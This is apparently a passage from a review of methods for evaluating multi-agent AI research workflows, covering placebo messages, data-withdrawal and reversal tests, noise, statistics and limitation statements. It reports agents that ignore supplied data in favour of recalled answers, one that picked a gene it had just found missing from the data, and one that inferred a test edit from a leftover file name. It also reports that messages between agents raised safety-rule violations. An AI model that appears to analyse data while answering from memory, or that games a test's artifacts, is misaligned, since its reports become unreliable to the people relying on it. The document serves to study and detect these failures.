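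| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, more than half of the smaller model's 15-point gain remained when the messages were about the wrong problem. An ablation that only switched off communication would have made the whole gain look like an effect of message content. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same ablation would have made messages appear to have almost no effect, because the benefit of useful content cancelled out the harm done by receiving a message.

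Zhang and Emu also let the final agent write a message to itself with the same amount of computing. For the larger model on MATH-500, this gave no gain over having no message, while another agent's message about the wrong problem gave a gain of 8 points. Something generic in the other agent's messages seems to have helped, perhaps the extra computation they triggered. The samples are small, with 60 problems for the smaller model and 40 for the larger, so the exact split between generic and content effects is uncertain. For the smaller model, the 95% interval for the gain from content is 0.42 to 12.50 points.

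The content of a message can also account for most of its effect. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026) tested whether messages between agents lead one of them to break safety rules. In teams of four, on tasks the agent could have completed safely without help, real messages raised violations by 20.3 points over no message and by 16.4 points over a neutral placebo in the same format. Receiving a message, regardless of its content, therefore accounted for only about 4 points.

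A placebo can also test whether timing matters. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a system that warns an agent when a tool has silently failed. The placebo gave the same warning, but after a later result rather than the faulty one. Correctly timed warnings raised task completion by 0.88 points over the placebo, with an interval from −4.39 to 6.14, so there is no sign that detecting the right moment mattered. The same check is worth running on a reviewing agent in a scientific team, since telling agents to look again may help regardless of what the reviewer has found.

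Meaningless messages can make a team's members appear to know different things. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and an irrelevant message turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. Accuracy is still 60%, but someone who counts a question as solved if the model got it right either with or without the message will report 70%, and may conclude that the message supplied missing knowledge. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?*, measured this effect on multiple-choice questions by rotating the answer options or attaching a message written for another question. After they matched how often answers changed, these inputs reproduced a median of 76% of the apparent gain from real messages.

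There appears to be no published study that swaps artifacts between cases in a multi-agent scientific workflow. The experiments above use mathematics problems, quizzes and short synthetic tasks. A version for predicting outbreaks would be fairly simple. Testers would store every agent's report, give the climate agent a mosquito report from another region, change the place names so the mismatch is not obvious, and rerun every later step. They would also rerun the workflow with the correct mosquito report and with no mosquito report.

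The choice of the other region affects the result. A null control needs a report that carries no information about the case, and a randomly chosen one meets that need. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) instead takes some of its replacement messages only from questions with a different answer. This is a more sensitive test of whether an agent uses a message, but on a yes-or-no panel it makes every replacement misleading, so the gap between scores with right and wrong messages will overstate the value of the right ones. Comparison with the run that has no message guards against this mistake.

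A script does the scoring in Wang and Buehler's benchmark, so the swap would have to happen earlier, while agents are gathering and checking the evidence.

Testers can also check whether fresh agents reach the same result without what a system learned during its work. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, gave 96 fresh agents the same model, tools and starting information as a successful agent, but not its history or any new measurements. On two tasks with real data, none of the 96 matched its score. With no successes in $n$ attempts, the 99% upper confidence bound on the success rate is $1-0.01^{1/n}$, or 4.7% for 96 attempts. However, half of the 16 numbers in each scored table were the successful agent's own measurements, which the fresh agents had to guess, and this makes the result less impressive. To test coordination, testers could give isolated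 agents everything except the team's exchanges and count how many match the team's result.

### Data withdrawn and reversed

All these tests assume that agents use the scientific data. In October 2026, Zhang and Li tested this assumption in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* by editing the data and leaving the questions unchanged. They used 18 of BAISBench's 193 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells, and four synthetic genetics problems from GeneBench-Pro. Only 22 of the BAISBench questions could be decided by a single statistic from the supplied data, and the data did not support the official answer to four of those.

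Each question came with its original data and three edited versions. In the intact version, Zhang and Li shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed identifiers, which should not affect the answer. In the withdrawn version, they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in the reversed version, they made the data support a different option. They recalculated the statistic that determines the answer on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. An agent in an early trial had discovered an edit from a file name left inside a compressed file, so they also rewrote all the files in one standard way.

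One question concerns the gene that marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The answer is PECAM1, and all 16 runs, from five models, chose it with the original data. When Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, all 16 chose it again, though three reported that the data could not support an answer. Claude Opus 5.5 noted that the gene was missing and picked it as "the only option left". When Zhang and Li instead swapped the values of PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, only five runs switched to PAX7.

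Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if it is correct on the original data, changes or comes with a warning when the evidence is withdrawn, and follows the data when they are reversed. These are the results for the 18 questions:

| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed reversed data | Evidence-grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
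| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (using Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% without it, and 41% of their answers were evidence-grounded. Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent and the most responsive to evidence, partly because it often changed its answer when data was withdrawn without saying that anything was missing. If the definition of evidence-grounded requires an explicit warning, the share falls to between 17% and 28% for every agent. Chance variation explains little of this, since the Claude agents gave the same answer 98% of the time on the intact version, the same rate as when they reran the original data.

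To find out why agents ignored the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the questions with meaningless codes. Without data, the Claude agents' accuracy fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With data, it changed little, from 94% to 91%, so the agents could do the analysis. Replacing the names also raised the share of runs in which they followed reversed evidence from 58% to 93%, and the share of evidence-grounded answers from 39% to 69%. Evidently, the agents had sometimes relied on what they already knew about the genes instead of the data in the files.

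The agents may not have been wrong to rely on that knowledge. A biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marked blood vessels would suspect a labelling error. The question also asks which marker "was used" to identify the cells, and the correct answer is PECAM1 whatever an edited file contains. Zhang and Li reply that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict, and that agents followed the reversed data only slightly more often when the reversal was biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types (67%, compared with 61% overall). Hiding the names does not show whether the agents were wrong, because it removes both the temptation to recall an answer and any reason to suspect an error. The 41% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the agents reason well, but it is strong evidence that 95% accuracy does not measure data analysis.

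On the synthetic problems, prior knowledge helped little and the agents were limited mostly by precision. Opus 5.5 passed 42% of its runs, Sonnet 5 passed 17% and Haiku 4.5 passed none. Their answers changed to match the reversed data in 53% of runs. Two runs on unchanged data agreed about as often (47%).

### Why a single run cannot certify the use of data

Zhang and Li also prove that grading a single run cannot remove the problem, however carefully it is done. Any run on the original data, including its tool calls, outputs and final answer, could come from either of two agents, one that would change its answer if the data were reversed and one that would not. A grader who sees only that run must give both agents the same grade, so the grade cannot distinguish them.

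Although the proof rules out certainty, the written record can still provide evidence of whether an agent used the data. An agent that never opened the data file plainly did not use it, and one that calculated the deciding statistic just before answering probably did. But the record can be misleading, as with the agent that checked for PECAM1, found it missing and chose it anyway. Running the agent again on edited data directly tests whether it uses the data, which the record may not show.

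A complete provenance chain of hashed artifacts can show that an agent opened the mosquito survey and stored a table from it, but not that a different survey would have changed the final answer.

The same limit applies to *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), which covers more than 25,000 agent runs in eight scientific domains. A language model labelled the steps in the agents' records. By its labels, agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the records. This fits Zhang and Li's findings, but the models were older, and a record may omit a result that influenced the answer or mention one that did not.

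### How the score and the judges failed

The benchmark's score could not detect the problem because it was based on the original answer key. After Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents still received 77% of the available credit. When the data were reversed, agents lost points for following them and kept full marks for ignoring them. As a detector of runs that followed the reversed data, the score had an AUROC of 0.11, far worse than chance.

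Language models acting as judges did no better, although they could read a shortened record of each analysis. Opus 5.5 had an AUROC of 0.12 and GPT-5.6-Sol had 0.10. They too had the original key and graded mainly by agreement with it. When Zhang and Li told them that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer, their AUROCs rose to 0.83 and 0.73.

Adding the option "the provided data are insufficient" helped with withdrawn evidence. The Claude agents never chose it on the original data, but chose it in 57% of withdrawn runs and received 31% of the credit on withdrawn runs instead of 77%. The option made little difference to reversed data, where the evidence does support an answer. On the synthetic problems, the grader failed in the opposite way, by giving almost every agent zero. In one problem, the true value changed from 2.40 to −2.40 after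 the reversal. Opus 5.5's answer correctly changed sign with the data, from 1.87 to −1.87, but both answers were outside the permitted margin, so it got the same zero as an agent that had missed the reversal.

All these agents worked alone, so the results do not show whether a team would follow the evidence more closely. A team might do better if a reviewer insists on an answer that the data support, or worse if another agent's confident recollection overrides a correct analysis. Testers could reverse one channel in a multi-agent workflow, run a single agent on the same edited files, and compare how often each changes its conclusion. If the team's conclusion does not change, testers could use its stored artifacts to find where the reversed evidence was lost. An error in the mosquito agent's table would point to extraction, while a correct table followed by an unchanged conclusion would point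 to the exchange between agents or to the final judgement.

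## Run-to-run noise and small panels

Even a well-controlled comparison can mislead if the gap between two methods is no larger than chance would produce. Chance affects scores in two ways. An agent may answer the same case differently each time, so a system's score can change from run to run. The panel is also only a sample of the possible cases, so testers who chose 24 regions might have seen another method win with a different 24.

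Rerunning reduces run-to-run noise but not the uncertainty that comes from which cases are in the panel. A scripted rule that always returns the same answers has no run-to-run noise, but it can still win because the panel happens to contain many cases that suit it, and rerunning it on that panel would give the same result every time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, combines the two uncertainties in one formula. If testers run each of $n$ cases $K$ times and average the results, the variance of the overall score is

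$$\frac{V_{\text{cases}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}.$$

$V_{\text{cases}}$ measures how much the cases differ in difficulty, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ measures how much the score on a single case varies between runs. In Miller's example, the cases are spread evenly from those the system never gets right to those it always gets right, which makes $V_{\text{cases}}$ 1/12 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ 1/6. The table applies these values to a small panel. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and the true accuracy.

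| Cases | Runs of each case | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 0.102 |
| 24 | 4 | 96 | 0.072 |
| 24 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.059 |
| 96 | 1 | 96 | 0.051 |

Running 96 cases once is better than running 24 cases any number of times. Reruns are more useful when testers compare two methods on the same cases, because much of the variation in difficulty then cancels out. Wang (2025) examined more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that run-to-run noise was usually the larger part of the remaining noise.

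### How much a rerun can change a score

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve agent set-ups ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. This gave 60,000 runs on individual tasks. The best and worst of a set-up's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the set-up.

The spread remained when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choice, was set to zero. Small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests can still change a word. On one task, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The runs then searched different places, and only the second fixed the bug.

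Small panels make this noise larger. The typical standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. On 24 tasks of the same kind it would be about $1.5\sqrt{500/24}$, or 7 points. Testers who do only one run per task, as Liu and colleagues did in their study of three research systems, cannot separate this noise from differences in task difficulty.

An average score can also stay stable while individual results change from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent in which the overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 test points passed in some runs and failed in others. A team that presents an epidemic its workflow caught early should therefore report how often the workflow catches that epidemic across repeated runs.

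Rerunning a system does not remove differences caused by the equipment it runs on. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the same model attempted the same command-line tasks under different limits on computing resources. Its success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leads below 3 percentage points unless the testers have documented and matched the set-ups. Resource limits also matter when comparing a team with a single agent, because four agents with separate memory allowances may have four times as much memory as one.

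### A noise floor measured with coordination switched off

Testers can measure the noise floor by comparing a system with itself. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with two samples from the same model. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) found a similar method for coordination after setting out to compare two ways of sharing information between attempts at a task.

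The experiment used 100 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the agent. Three versions of the system each attempted every task twice. If the first attempt failed, its last three tool calls went into a shared store as warnings for the second. One version ignored the store. Another, called pull, added a summary of the warnings to the agent's instructions. The third, called intercept, attached a warning whenever the agent repeated a stored call.

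During the first attempt the store was empty, so neither pull nor intercept had any warnings to pass on. All three versions should have performed alike, but these were the gaps in percentage points:

| Comparison on first attempts | First run | Second run | Both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull minus intercept | +18 | −3 | +7.5 |
| No coordination minus intercept | +10 | 0 | +5 |
| Pull minus no coordination | +8 | −3 | +2.5 |

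In the first run, pull succeeded where intercept failed on 27 tasks, and the reverse happened on 9 ($p$ = 0.012 after correction for the three comparisons). Alone, this would have looked like good evidence for pull. But when Kaliyev and Maryanskyy reran the same 100 tasks with a second seed, which gave a fresh set of model responses, pull came out 3 points behind.

The cleanest comparison is between intercept and no coordination, because neither does anything when the store is empty, whereas pull still runs its summary program, even though the program returns the instructions unchanged. Over both runs, the gap between intercept and no coordination was 5 points (95% interval −2 to +12), which is consistent with no difference.

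By chance alone, a corrected $p$ of 0.012 or less would appear at most about once in 80 such sets of comparisons. The 18-point gap may have been such a chance result, or something like the state of the model provider's servers could have affected many tasks in the same run. One more run showed that the gap was not a dependable advantage.

The first attempts also distorted the overall averages. Across both attempts in the first run, pull succeeded 58% of the time and intercept 49%. On second attempts, the only ones the warnings could affect, all three versions succeeded 54% of the time. Pull's entire 9-point lead therefore came from first attempts, which coordination could not affect.

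### Counting only the trials where coordination is active

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy propose coordination-active pass^k. Ordinary pass^k is the share of tasks that a system solves in all $k$ attempts. The new version includes only trials that began with something already in the store. In their experiment, these are second attempts at tasks that both versions being compared had failed the first time.

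On the 29 tasks that pull and intercept had both failed, each solved 28% at the second attempt. On the tasks that pull and the uncoordinated version had both failed, pull solved 14% and the uncoordinated version solved 29%. On those that intercept and the uncoordinated version had both failed, intercept solved 20% and the uncoordinated version solved 34%. The warnings may have done harm, but the uncoordinated version's outcomes differed from pull's on only 8 tasks and from intercept's on only 17, too few to tell.

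For a scientific workflow, the active cases would be those in which one agent's result reached another before the final answer. Testers should compare the team with a single agent on those cases. If agents exchange results only when they are stuck, the active cases will be the hardest, and comparing them with the team's other cases would make coordination look harmful. Someone deciding whether to use the workflow still needs its score on the whole panel.

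### How many tasks a gain requires

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that testers need 249 paired tasks to detect a gain of 10 points and 1,003 to detect a gain of 5. Both figures follow closely from

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,d}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gain and $d$ is the share of tasks on which exactly one of the two systems succeeds, 0.32 in their first run. Halving the gain roughly quadruples the number of tasks.

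The retail benchmark has only 114 public tasks, so Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate how many times testers would have to run it to reach these totals. Three runs would be enough to detect a 10-point gain on those tasks, but they would not show whether the gain extends to other customer requests, because rerunning adds no new cases.

Low power also exaggerates the gains that do reach significance. With 100 tasks and the same rate of disagreement, a gap must be at least about 11 points to be significant, so a real gain of 5 points can reach significance only if chance makes the measured gain more than twice as large.

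Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared ten published gains with their own results. Seven were below 12 points, the top of the interval for the clean comparison, and an eighth was below 15, roughly the top of the interval for pull against intercept. They warn that comparing the gains this way mixes different models, tasks, metrics and sample sizes, and that any of the gains may be real in its original setting. One of the seven is measured in points on a text-similarity score, not percentage points.

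The warning matters more than the count. With 1,000 tasks instead of 100, chance gaps would be about a third as large, so a 5-point gain could be well above the noise. The noise floor also varies between settings, so it needs to be measured for each benchmark. In trials with 30 tasks, the first-attempt gaps reached 20 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on retail tasks but were about zero for Haiku on airline tasks.

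### The standard error of an AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the uncertainty that comes from a limited number of cases. For an AUROC of $A$ with $n_+$ positives and $n_-$ controls, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+n_-}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random control, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random controls. Testers can estimate both from the data or use the approximations $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$.

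For an AUROC of 0.95, $A^2$ is 0.9025, $Q_1$ is 0.9048 and $Q_2$ is 0.9256. With 12 positives and 12 controls, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0475+11(0.0023)+11(0.0231)}{144}}=0.048.$$

With 100 of each, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.0475+99(0.0023)+99(0.0231)}{10{,}000}}=0.016.$$

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. This gives 0.92 to 0.98 for the larger panel and 0.86 to 1.04 for the smaller one, although an AUROC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil recommend an asymmetric interval when this happens. The 12 positives and 12 controls form 144 pairs, but each case appears in 12 of them, so by this formula they give only about as much precision as 21 independent pairs. The exact 95% interval for 20 correct pairs out of 21 is 0.76 to almost 1.

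Testers therefore cannot confidently distinguish this method from one whose true AUROC is 0.80. The formula also assumes that they drew the positives and controls independently, so it is only approximate for matched panels.

Perfect scores cause a worse problem, because the formula gives them a standard error of zero. This happens with ordinary percentages too. If a method orders all 12 matched pairs correctly, the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which here runs from 76% to 100%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

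### Why shared cases need a paired test

Two methods run on the same panel share its easy and hard cases, so a test that treats their scores as independent usually overestimates the uncertainty in the difference between them. A paired test accounts for the shared cases by using the difference in scores on each one.

Suppose a team solves 60 of 100 tasks and an equally equipped single agent solves 50. An unpaired test gives a $p$ of about 0.15 whichever tasks they solved. The sign test ignores tasks on which both succeed or both fail, and asks how often chance would split the remaining tasks at least as unevenly:

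| Tasks solved by | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 30 |
| Team only | 12 | 30 |
| Single agent only | 2 | 20 |
| Neither | 38 | 20 |
| Sign test $p$ | 0.013 | 0.20 |

In example A, the two systems disagree on 14 tasks. If each were equally likely to win a disagreement, a split of 12 to 2 or more uneven, in either direction, would have probability

$$\frac{2(1+14+91)}{2^{14}}=0.013.$$

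In example B, the same 10-point lead could easily be luck, because the systems disagree on 50 tasks and split them 30 to 20. Readers cannot tell these examples apart if testers publish only the two totals.

For AUROC, the paired calculation uses the correlation $r$ between the two estimates:

$$SE_{\text{gap}}=\sqrt{SE_1^2+SE_2^2-2r\,SE_1SE_2}.$$

Suppose two AUROCs, measured on the same 100 positives and 100 controls, are 0.95 and 0.90. If $r$ is 0.6, the standard error of the gap is 0.018 in a paired test and 0.028 in an unpaired one. Pairing therefore makes the 0.05 gap significant, at 2.7 standard errors instead of 1.8. With 12 positives and 12 controls, even the paired standard error is 0.054, which is larger than the gap.

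*A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) shows how to obtain the correlation by assuming bell-shaped distributions of scores. *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves* (DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson, 1988) provides a test without that assumption, now a standard choice. The sign-flip test from the previous section is safer on very small panels because it doesn't rely on a large-sample approximation.

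### Many metrics and many arms

A benchmark with four comparators and five metrics involves 20 significance tests, so luck alone may well produce a significant gain, as it did with the 20 useless channels in the section on scoring. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, so each test would need a $p$ below 0.0025.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and misses fewer real effects. Testers order the $p$-values from smallest to largest and compare the first with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. With four values of 0.010, 0.016, 0.020 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first three pass, while only the first would pass under Bonferroni. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), eight of 27 comparisons were significant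 before Holm's correction and three afterwards.

Whether a correction for multiple comparisons is necessary depends on the claim. A team needs to correct for four tests if it will announce success when its workflow beats any one of four comparators. No correction is needed if the workflow must beat all four, because every extra test makes that claim harder to support. The number of tests should include comparisons that the team ran but left out of the paper.

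Correction is no substitute for a second run. Pull's 18-point lead survived Bonferroni and still disappeared.

### What a claimed tie needs

A non-significant gap may be zero, or it may be large but poorly measured. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, say that confusing these cases is one of the most widespread errors in the scientific literature. Repeating a small study doesn't fix the problem. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, point out that several large projects counted two non-significant results as a successful replication, an outcome that is almost guaranteed if both samples are small enough.

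To support a claim of a tie, testers need an equivalence test. They first declare a margin, the largest gap they consider too small to matter. They then run two tests, one for each direction, to see whether the data rule out a gap larger than the margin. Passing both tests at the 5% level is the same as having a 90% confidence interval for the gap that lies entirely within the margin in both directions.

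The margin should match the smallest difference that the testers declared would count as a gain. In the outbreak example from the section on scoring, that was 0.05 AUROC. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes four possible outcomes, shown here with invented results:

| Gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.020 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.03 to 0.09 | Different |
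| 0.01 | 0.020 | −0.03 to 0.05 | −0.02 to 0.04 | Equivalent |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Different, but too little to matter |
| 0.03 | 0.040 | −0.05 to 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.10 | Undecided |

In the third row, the lower end of the 95% interval is just above zero before rounding. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, found real examples of this outcome. Four models had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well inside the declared margin of 10.

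Suppose a coordinated workflow and a simple sum both score 0.95 on 12 positives and 12 controls, with a correlation of 0.6. The 90% interval for the gap extends about 0.07 either side of zero, which exceeds an equivalence margin of 0.05, so the result is undecided despite the identical scores. With 100 of each, the interval extends 0.024 either side, and the testers can call the methods equivalent. If the two methods are equal, a panel needs about 70 positives and 70 controls for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. These figures use the large-sample approximation, which is rough for the smallest panel.

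Testers with a small panel can still report the tightest margin their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for AUROC. In the 12-case example, they could report that any difference is probably smaller than 0.07. Coordination could still have produced a gain of 0.05, the smallest gain they had said would matter.

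## Limitation statements: saying what a result does not show

A useful limitation statement includes the claim it restricts, the reason, the likely direction of the error, and the test that would remove the doubt. For example, reporting that a 24-case panel cannot rule out a gain of 0.05 tells readers more than calling the panel small.

Suppose a four-agent workflow beats a single agent at predicting outbreaks by 0.06 AUROC, but the team used twice as many tokens. The builders could write, "Results may depend on computational resources." That is true of nearly every AI experiment, so readers learn nothing about this one. A stronger version would be:

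> The workflow's 0.06 lead over the single agent does not show that exchange between agents helped, because the workflow used twice as many tokens. The extra tokens probably inflate the lead. Rerunning the single agent with the same number of tokens would show by how much.

Readers now know to doubt the benefit of coordination but can still believe that the workflow, as run, scored higher. A caution that would fit unchanged into an unrelated paper is probably generic. *BAGELS* (2025), a benchmark for finding limitations in papers, notes that authors who have to disclose limitations sometimes do so in generic or irrelevant terms.

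The direction of the error is often the hardest part of a limitation statement to write. Extra tokens usually raise the score, and an extractor who knows the labels usually inflates it. A small panel can make the score too high or too low, so reporting an interval is better than guessing the direction.

### Drafting the statement before the results

Benchmark builders can see most limitations before anyone runs the benchmark. They know which comparators they have left out, which regions their inclusion rule excludes and who will extract the evidence. Writing these limitations down with the scoring rules may prompt them to fix some before the run, for example by giving the single agent the same budget as the multi-agent workflow.

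Before the results are in, the builders also don't know which outcome they will have to explain. Afterward, they may play down an unequal budget if the team won, or blame a step limit that nobody had mentioned if it lost.

A draft limitation statement can cover several outcomes, for example by noting that equal scores would not establish a tie because the panel is too small. Builders can add problems that arise during the runs and mark them as later additions.

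### Changing the title and abstract

If a limitation narrows a claim, the narrower wording should appear everywhere the claim does, including the title and abstract. For the example above, "A four-agent workflow outscores a single agent with a smaller budget on past outbreaks" would be an accurate title, while "Coordinated agents improve outbreak prediction" would be misleading. The abstract could give both budgets next to the 0.06.

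Most readers would take the original title to mean that coordination caused the improvement. The builders might defend it as literally true, since the agents were coordinated and the predictions did improve. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that authors should have evidence for what a title, abstract or press release implies, as well as for what it literally says.

Under the checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, authors should state important assumptions and limitations in the abstract or introduction (reproduced in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, 2026). Many abstracts in other fields are written less carefully. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate the strength of each article's main claim in different sections. Outside the social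 sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in abstracts and conclusions than in discussions.

Software may help authors find such claims. In *RIGOURATE*, James, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a model that scores how far a claim goes beyond its paper's evidence. They used 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 machine-learning papers. The dataset's scores, which came from language models, agreed fairly well with two experts' scores (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement), but each expert rated only 30 claims.

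### Station and the credit for decentralization

*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) studies Station, an environment where six agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and write papers for one another. Du and Chung added a Supervisor, an agent that keeps the others on their chosen directions, and Meta Reflection, a periodic review in which each agent criticises its own work.

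For three published papers, Du and Chung gave the agents the research question and experimental materials but withheld the findings and disabled web access. They had already divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 items. GPT-5.5 then judged how many of these items each system's final report had recovered, with supporting evidence:

| Subject of the paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2, with three different models |
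|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a game-playing AI | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1% to 19.2% |
| Hidden structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4% to 37.0% |
| How recurrent networks remember | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0% to 11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4% to 20.6% |

In an appendix, Du and Chung write, "We do not attribute Station's performance gains specifically to decentralization". Both comparators have a central controller, but the systems also followed different workflows, and Station combined agents from three model families, whereas the comparators did not mix families in the same research role. Du and Chung call for controlled comparisons and separate ablations to isolate the effect of each design choice.

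This statement omits only the likely direction of the error. A mixture of models probably helps, since different models may overlook different things. If so, crediting the whole lead to decentralization would overstate its value.

Du and Chung matched experiment time but not output tokens. On the planning task, however, Station had recovered 72.4% of the findings a third of the way through its run. By then it had written about as many tokens as Codex Multiagent-v2 wrote in total and had used less experiment time, so neither tokens nor experiment time can explain its lead over Codex on that task.

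Removing both the Supervisor and Meta Reflection lowered recovery on the planning task from 75.8% to 57.9%, which is still three times the best comparator's score. Most of the lead must therefore come from something else, such as the mixture of models, the decentralized organisation or the shared archive of papers. The ablation also changes the mixture of models slightly, because GPT-5.5 writes every agent's Meta Reflection.

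The models may also have seen some of the findings in training. Their knowledge cutoffs run from January 2025 to January 2026, and the planning paper appeared in April 2025. Du and Chung reply that the comparators and direct questioning failed to recover most of the findings, and that a recalled finding earned no credit without experimental evidence. Simple recall is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, although in a mixed team one model's partial memory could guide the others.

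The limitations appendix does not mention that Chung is also an author of the planning paper, the source of the task on which Station had its largest lead. All the systems received the same materials, so this need not have favoured Station, but readers should know about it.

Du and Chung put one important qualification in an appendix, far from the claim it affects. In another task, Station's agents studied how one language model passes on a preference for cats to another through unrelated training data. The preference transferred best when the adapter, the small set of weights added during training, was of intermediate size. The main text reports that human researchers independently found the same pattern. The appendix adds that the pattern disappeared in later work, after a researcher tuned the learning rate for each adapter size and used enough data. The agents' agreement with the human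 researchers was therefore weaker evidence of a general discovery than the main text suggests.

### An abstract broader than its appendix

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often ignored evidence, and concluded in their abstract that "scaffold engineering alone cannot repair" such failures. They tested two simple scaffolds, which differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls. The choice of scaffold accounted for 1.5% of the explained variation in success, compared with 41.4% for the models' reasoning ability.

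In an appendix on scope, the paper excludes multi-agent designs such as debate and delegation to specialists. It states that its scores "bound what minimal scaffolds achieve rather than what is achievable in general". Someone who reads only the abstract could conclude that adding a reviewing agent would be pointless, although the study never tested one.

The 1.5% also depends on the choice of scaffolds. Suppose three models have average scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and two similar scaffolds shift each score up or down by 0.02. The scaffolds then account for 1.5% of the variance. If testers add a team design that raises every model's score 0.30 above its original average, the scaffolds' share rises to 43%, even though the models are the same.

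The best support for the broader claim comes from an experiment in which Ríos-García and colleagues gave agents part of the record of an earlier successful run. On tasks that required planning a synthesis or testing hypotheses, this helped only when the record was nearly complete, so hints about how to start were evidently not enough. But unlike a record of past steps, a reviewing agent could object to an agent's next mistake. The appendix supports a narrower claim for the abstract, that switching between two simple scaffolds made little difference.

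### Are limitation statements a ritual?

Recent studies of machine-learning papers give some support to the objection that authors add limitation statements because conferences require them, and that the statements affect neither the research nor its readers.

In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify the contents of 16,067 limitations sections from two leading language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP. Fewer than 10% of papers had such a section before it became compulsory. The share rose to 97.8% at the first conference with the rule, in 2022, and was 100% at EMNLP 2025.

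The typical section since then has been about 140 words long, but the average number of kinds of limitation it covers rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025. The share of sections that mention limited scope, such as testing only small models, rose from about 30% to over 65%. The rule may have encouraged authors to list more limitations briefly, but the rise of large language models in the same years could also have changed what they had to disclose.

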